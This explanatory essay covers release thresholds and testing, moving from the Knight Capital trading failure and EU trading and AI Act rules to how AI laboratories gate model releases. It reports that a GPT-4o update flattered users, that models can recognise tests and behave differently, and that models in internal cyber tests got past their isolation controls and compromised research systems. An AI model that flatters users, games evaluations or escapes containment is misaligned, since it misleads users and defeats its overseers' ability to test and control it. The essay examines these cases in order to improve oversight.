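In July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital was preparing its conventional, non-AI order-routing software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on August 1. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

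The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When customers' orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which split each order into smaller ones and kept sending them. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that made Power Peg stop, and it had not retested the program. The server turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

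A stricter test of the new code would not have helped, because the new code worked. Installing it in stages didn't help either, because the exchange's programme had not yet opened and the servers received none of the orders that would have exposed the mistake. A staged deployment tests new software only if the software does its new job at each stage. When Knight tried to roll back the update, it made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been updated correctly, and those began running Power Peg too.

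An enforced limit would have contained the damage. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits.

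US rules already required automatic limits, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under them. The EU's regulation has a similar requirement. It also makes firms count how often a strategy repeats and shut it off after a set number, until a designated employee turns it back on.

### Guidance on AI in trading

The trading regulation doesn't mention AI. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explained how the regulation should apply to AI in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. A firm should consider new tests after it retrains a machine-learning component. It should also watch for small recalibrations that add up to a material change nobody has tested, as in the example of the radio agent whose dropped-call rate rises gradually over ten approvals. Compliance staff should understand how AI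 affects the algorithm's decisions.

In advice that closely fits Knight's accident, ESMA expects a firm whose software splits a large order into small ones to check the running total against the original order, because each small order can look harmless while the software is stuck in a loop.

Firms choose nearly all the numbers. ESMA lets them set their automatic order limits "at their discretion", taking account of their tolerance for risk and how easily each instrument trades. Traders should not set these limits alone or be able to override them, and firms should justify them with data. Firms should also count how often each limit blocks an order, because a limit that never blocks anything may be too loose.

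The regulation sets a few numbers itself, though none concerns how well an algorithm must trade. Each year, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's pace, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $12 million in that time, so an alert can't replace an automatic block.

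ESMA notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk. The Act's rules on thresholds are more likely to affect agents that run infrastructure.

### Thresholds and human oversight in the AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The radio agent's earlier limit of 0.1% on changes that cut off emergency calls, which was tested with 2,995 clean trials, would be such a threshold. But the Act doesn't specify a failure rate, confidence level or sample size, so a provider could argue that a 1% limit is appropriate and stop after 299 clean trials.

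Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. They should also be aware that they may trust it too much. The Act does not require a person to approve each action. The engineer on night duty would need a way to stop the radio agent and restore the earlier tilts, but the Act does not say how quickly that has to work.

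If a mobile operator buys the agent, the supplier is normally the provider, so the supplier picks the thresholds and runs the tests. A trading firm, by contrast, remains fully responsible for testing software it has bought. The mobile operator can still demand a stricter threshold in its contract. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives the operator a basis for comparison.

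| | Trading regulation | AI Act, for a high-risk network agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests cover | Unintended behaviour, disorderly trading, market stress, connection to venues | Performance against metrics and thresholds set beforehand |
| Who picks the numbers | The trading firm, apart from a few in the regulation | The provider |
| Who runs the tests | The trading firm | The provider |
| Who approves | A person designated by senior management | The provider, which declares that the system complies |
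| Limited start | Required | Not required |
| After release | Live monitoring, automatic blocks, a yearly report | Human oversight, monitoring by the provider |

The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release, but it doesn't require them to start on a small scale. It also doesn't require an outsider to confirm the results for a network agent. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

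### When a network agent counts as high-risk

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. EU law counts public mobile networks, data centres and cloud services as digital infrastructure. An agent working on a mobile network is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component.

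SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, which summarises the Commission's view, describes two ways an agent can qualify. Its purpose may be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or its failure may endanger them whatever its purpose. The July amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

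The rules do not apply yet, so the classifications below are predictions.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one-degree tilt changes to speed up downloads, only where other cells overlap | Probably not | Its purpose is performance, and a mistake mainly slows downloads |
| Reserves capacity for emergency calls when the network is overloaded | Probably | Its purpose is to protect people |
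| Switches off quiet cells to save energy, including some that provide an area's only coverage | Probably | Its purpose is efficiency, but a mistake could stop someone calling an ambulance |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | The Act's introduction gives this as an example of a safety component |

The energy-saving agent is the hardest case. Its provider could argue that a phone can usually make an emergency call over a rival's network, which is a good argument in a city but not in a valley with a single mast. The provider could also design the agent so that it cannot switch off a cell that provides an area's only coverage, which might take it out of the high-risk class. Having an engineer approve each decision would not change the classification, because human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to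 Cuatrecasas, another law firm.

The Commission published those guidelines for consultation on May 19, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The amendment changed the definition of a safety component two months later, so the draft may not match the final law.

The provider makes the first judgement on whether its system, despite falling under Annex III, meets the conditions for an exemption because it poses no significant risk. If the provider concludes that it does, it must document that conclusion before release, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

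### New dates and late standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It left the wording of Articles 9 and 14 unchanged.

The European Union postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A standard could specify how to choose test cases, how many to run and how to calculate the margin of error, all of which Article 9 leaves open. It would probably not set a single threshold, because the same article applies to systems that mark exams and systems that protect a water supply. Until the standards are ready, providers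 have to work out for themselves which thresholds are "appropriate".

A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system before the new date can also keep supplying the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a supplier that sold its first radio agent in November 2027 could sell the same agent to other operators for years without testing it against any threshold. This would depend largely on whether regulators treated monthly retraining as a significant change in design.

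### Should the law state the numbers?

The best reason for letting firms set their own limits is that they use algorithms differently. An order size that is routine for shares in a large bank could swing the share price of a small company, so a single legal maximum would be too low for one or too high for the other. Mobile networks also differ, so one legal limit would not suit them all.

Fixed numbers also become outdated. The agents in CTBench missed most root causes. If a legislature had based a minimum on their performance, every new agent might soon pass, and a provider that had met the minimum would have less reason to aim higher.

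The objection is that a firm can still choose in advance a threshold its agent already meets, because developers usually know roughly how well their agent performs before the official test. Lowering the pass mark from 95 to 90 out of 100 would raise the earlier 93% agent's chance of passing from 29% to 91%, and its provider would still have defined the threshold beforehand.

Firms can also misjudge their own controls in good faith. Before its accident, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the US rule. The SEC found that Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In the EU, ESMA and national regulators found in a 2024 review that firms' practices on order limits often diverged and were "not always robust".

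Under the AI Act, authorities could argue that a pass mark of 90 is not appropriate to the system's purpose. But they would have to argue this separately for each system, often after its release, and with no number in the law to support them.

A law can also state a number but let the resulting limit differ between firms. The trading regulation's stress test, for example, is set at twice the firm's own recent peak, so it rises as the firm grows. For network agents, a law could require 95% confidence that the agent causes no more serious failures than the engineers or software it replaces. Providers would still choose how to measure failures, but they could no longer pick any failure rate they liked. However, many operators don't know how often their engineers' changes cause serious failures, and an operator with a poor record would get an easy threshold.

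## How AI laboratories decide that a model may be released

A mobile operator can list the tasks it wants a radio agent to do and test the agent on them. An AI laboratory can't list every use of a general-purpose model, because people will ask the same model for computer code, a holiday plan and advice about a divorce. The laboratory still has to choose a limited number of things to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update without specifically testing how much the model flattered and agreed with users, and withdrew it within days because it did so too much.

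### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's review.

OpenAI's review had four parts. Offline tests scored the model on skills such as maths, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talked with it at length and judged how it felt to use. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. Finally, in what amounts to a canary release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which versions they preferred and how they used it.

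The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It reached everyone on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

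OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The trial with users was misleading on this point because people often like agreement, so a more sycophantic model can get more approval. The approval figure may have risen because of the fault it should have exposed. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely but would still have been misleading. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. Bista's advice to network engineers not to treat the training reward as a test score applies here.

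The update also combined several changes, and testing each one separately could not replace testing them together. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that in combination they may have made the model sycophantic.

A direct test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build. OpenAI could have written 1,000 conversations in which the user is mistaken or about to do something reckless, and counted how often each version encouraged them. If the old version did so in 50 and the company would tolerate 10 more, a new version that did so in 120 would fail, however much people liked it. It is harder to know which faults to test for. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and the testers' unease was another hint, but neither provided a measurement that could be compared with a threshold.

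OpenAI has since said that hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems can each block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when trials with users look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

A tester's unease can now stop a release, though OpenAI does not say how much unease is enough. When a launch date is near, a good score could easily outweigh a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" again. The company could decide how much unease is enough before testing starts, as careful cloud teams do with numerical thresholds. For instance, objections from two testers out of ten might delay a launch until someone has written a test for whatever worries them.

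The speed of the rollout mattered too. The update went from a small trial to all ChatGPT users in about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so stopping at 10% until Monday would have spared up to 450 million people. OpenAI might not have spotted the fault as quickly, though, since the earlier trial had also looked good.

### Thresholds that call for more protection

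Laboratories also use capability thresholds, which work in almost the opposite way to the threshold the radio agent has to reach to go live. A model that reaches a capability threshold has shown that it can do something dangerous, and its developer has to add safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

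| | Performance threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Example | At least 95% of the radio agent's changes succeed | The model can break into well-protected systems unaided |
| Effect of reaching it | The agent may go live | The developer must add safeguards |
| More dangerous test error | Overstating what the agent can do | Understating what the model can do |
| What matters over many attempts | Whether all of them succeed (pass^k) | Whether any of them succeeds (pass@k) |

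The last row changes how a tester should read a low score. A 1% success rate would make a radio agent useless, but a model that broke into a bank in 1% of attempts would be dangerous, because an attacker who let it try 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting in. A test of 20 attempts would probably miss this danger, since the model would fail all 20 about 82% of the time.

Developers have to try hard to get a dangerous result when they test a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists this among the elements that developers' policies share. Most of the idea behind these policies is older than the current frameworks. In 2023 the UK government described a practice in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and are prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in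 place.

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, the laboratory must decide whether the safeguards are good enough, which is another performance threshold. The standard "sufficiently minimized" has no number attached. Someone who can make 300 independent attempts will probably get past a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, unless the company bans the account first. A useful threshold for the filter would therefore specify how many attempts it must withstand.

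OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless competitor could then lower the standard for others. Waymo's targets, by contrast, refer to human drivers, so another robotaxi company's poor safety record cannot lower them.

### From research to staff use to release

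In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
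| Release | The public and other organisations | The model's own behaviour, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI treats the step from research to staff use as a large change in risk. A model in staff use can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and the company's own infrastructure. Before allowing that, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. For release, it runs a wider set of tests and publishes results, and outsiders also test the most capable models. Reviewers also use the alerts that monitoring raised during staff use as evidence for the release decision. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release. It had already dropped a new model's release over safety concerns in late September, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

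OpenAI also wants to move towards safety cases, the kind of structured argument that California now requires of robotaxi companies. A safety case for the radio agent might start with the claim that the agent will not cut off emergency calls. The supporting evidence could be 2,995 clean trials, software that prevents the agent from switching off an area's only cell, and a rehearsed rollback. A reviewer would then look for weaknesses in that evidence, such as trials that all took place in cities or a year-old list of the cells that must stay on.

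A safety case suits a general-purpose model better than a single score, because the developer has to explain why its tests cover the risks that matter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. Reviewers may also accept an argument because they already want to, so a good deal depends on who they are. The California DMV judges Waymo's safety case, while most of OpenAI's reviewers work for OpenAI.

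Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capability levels in their frameworks. METR found that such policies generally include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of internal and external oversight, though approaches differ between developers. OpenAI's November arrangements are unusual in treating use by staff as a separate step with its own review. For the same stage, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one. A waiting period is hard to game because it doesn't depend on a test result, but it only gives people time to look for problems, which they may still miss.

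### Who decides and who tests

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules, but the November document keeps both the advisory group and the committee. Like Waymo's review of each software version, this process has several layers of scrutiny, all within one organisation.

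Outsiders now have a larger role in testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded assessment goes further than testing a finished model from outside because assessors on site can also see how the company monitors the model.

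The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested several laboratories' models before release. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with laboratories that give it early access to new models for testing. An outside test can show that a developer has underestimated its model, but neither arrangement gives the tester a formal vote on the release.

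Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to go further and names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report that the audits would be independent and that Amodei suggests giving the government authority to block training or releases. An outside body would then be an approver, a role that none of the laboratories' own frameworks gives it.

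Critics of the plan include David Sacks, a White House adviser, who called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large laboratories can afford audits that might put a small rival out of business. Limiting the rules to the most advanced models would address much of this criticism, because a company that can pay to train one can probably pay for an audit.

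In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei also says that it should not, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Who should write the rules remains in dispute. Karpf's objection still stands if laboratories draft the thresholds and a public body only checks them.

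Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should stay liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. Liability would give a developer that passed a weak release test a reason to look for what the test missed.

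OpenAI has proposed that laboratories share a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Under a shared rule, laboratories could no longer use a rival's lower standards as an excuse. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not said where the threshold would lie or how a laboratory would pass the check.

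Congress may take up some of this after Democrats gain control in January 2027, though Stanton thinks the White House may be unreceptive.

### When the test itself is unreliable

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses. A passing score then shows only how the model behaves when it may know it is being tested. Suppose a model gets through 2,995 trials without a serious failure, which would normally rule out failure rates above 0.1%. If it recognised 80% of them as tests, only the other 599 are good evidence about real use, and those rule out only rates above 0.5%. A developer that doesn't know the proportion can't calculate a limit, and adding more trials of the same kind won't help.

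An approver should therefore give more weight to how a model behaves in monitored work, and to limits that hold however it behaves. For example, if the radio agent's software cannot switch off an area's only cell, that limit holds whether or not the agent knew about the test.

### Learning from use when harm can start inside the company

The need for evidence from real work is also the main argument for releasing models in stages. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science and lists "learning from iterative deployment" among the company's principles. The GPT-4o update gives this some support, since two days of public use showed OpenAI a fault that weeks of review can miss. Staged release works best for faults like this, which appear quickly and which a company can remove by withdrawing the update. Even then, the rollback could not undo any decision that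 someone had already made with the chatbot's encouragement.

The argument is weaker for a model that can act on computer systems, because having few users no longer guarantees little harm. If 5,000 employees try a model before release, they are 0.001% of the number who used ChatGPT each week in 2025, but they may give it unusually broad access to the company's source code and infrastructure. A mistake there could affect every later user, or people who have never used the company's products.

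Models have caused harm before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a sufficiently capable model can itself be risky, so its developer needs a safety check before testing as well as after it. That is a good reason for OpenAI to want safety documentation before training continues, and to apply the Critical level whether or not it plans to release the model.

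Staff use can still be a good way to learn about a model. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents and strengthened its monitoring before resuming. The public never used that version in its earlier state. A supporter of staged release could fairly count this as a success, but a critic could reply that the model was already working on real systems when the incidents happened.

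A laboratory can reduce that risk by dividing staff use into stages too. It might start with 50 employees and a model that can read documents but not change code, then add one permission each time the model completes a set number of monitored tasks without a serious incident. Similarly, European law requires trading firms to put cautious limits on an algorithm even after it has passed its tests. AI laboratories face less outside pressure to take such precautions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.
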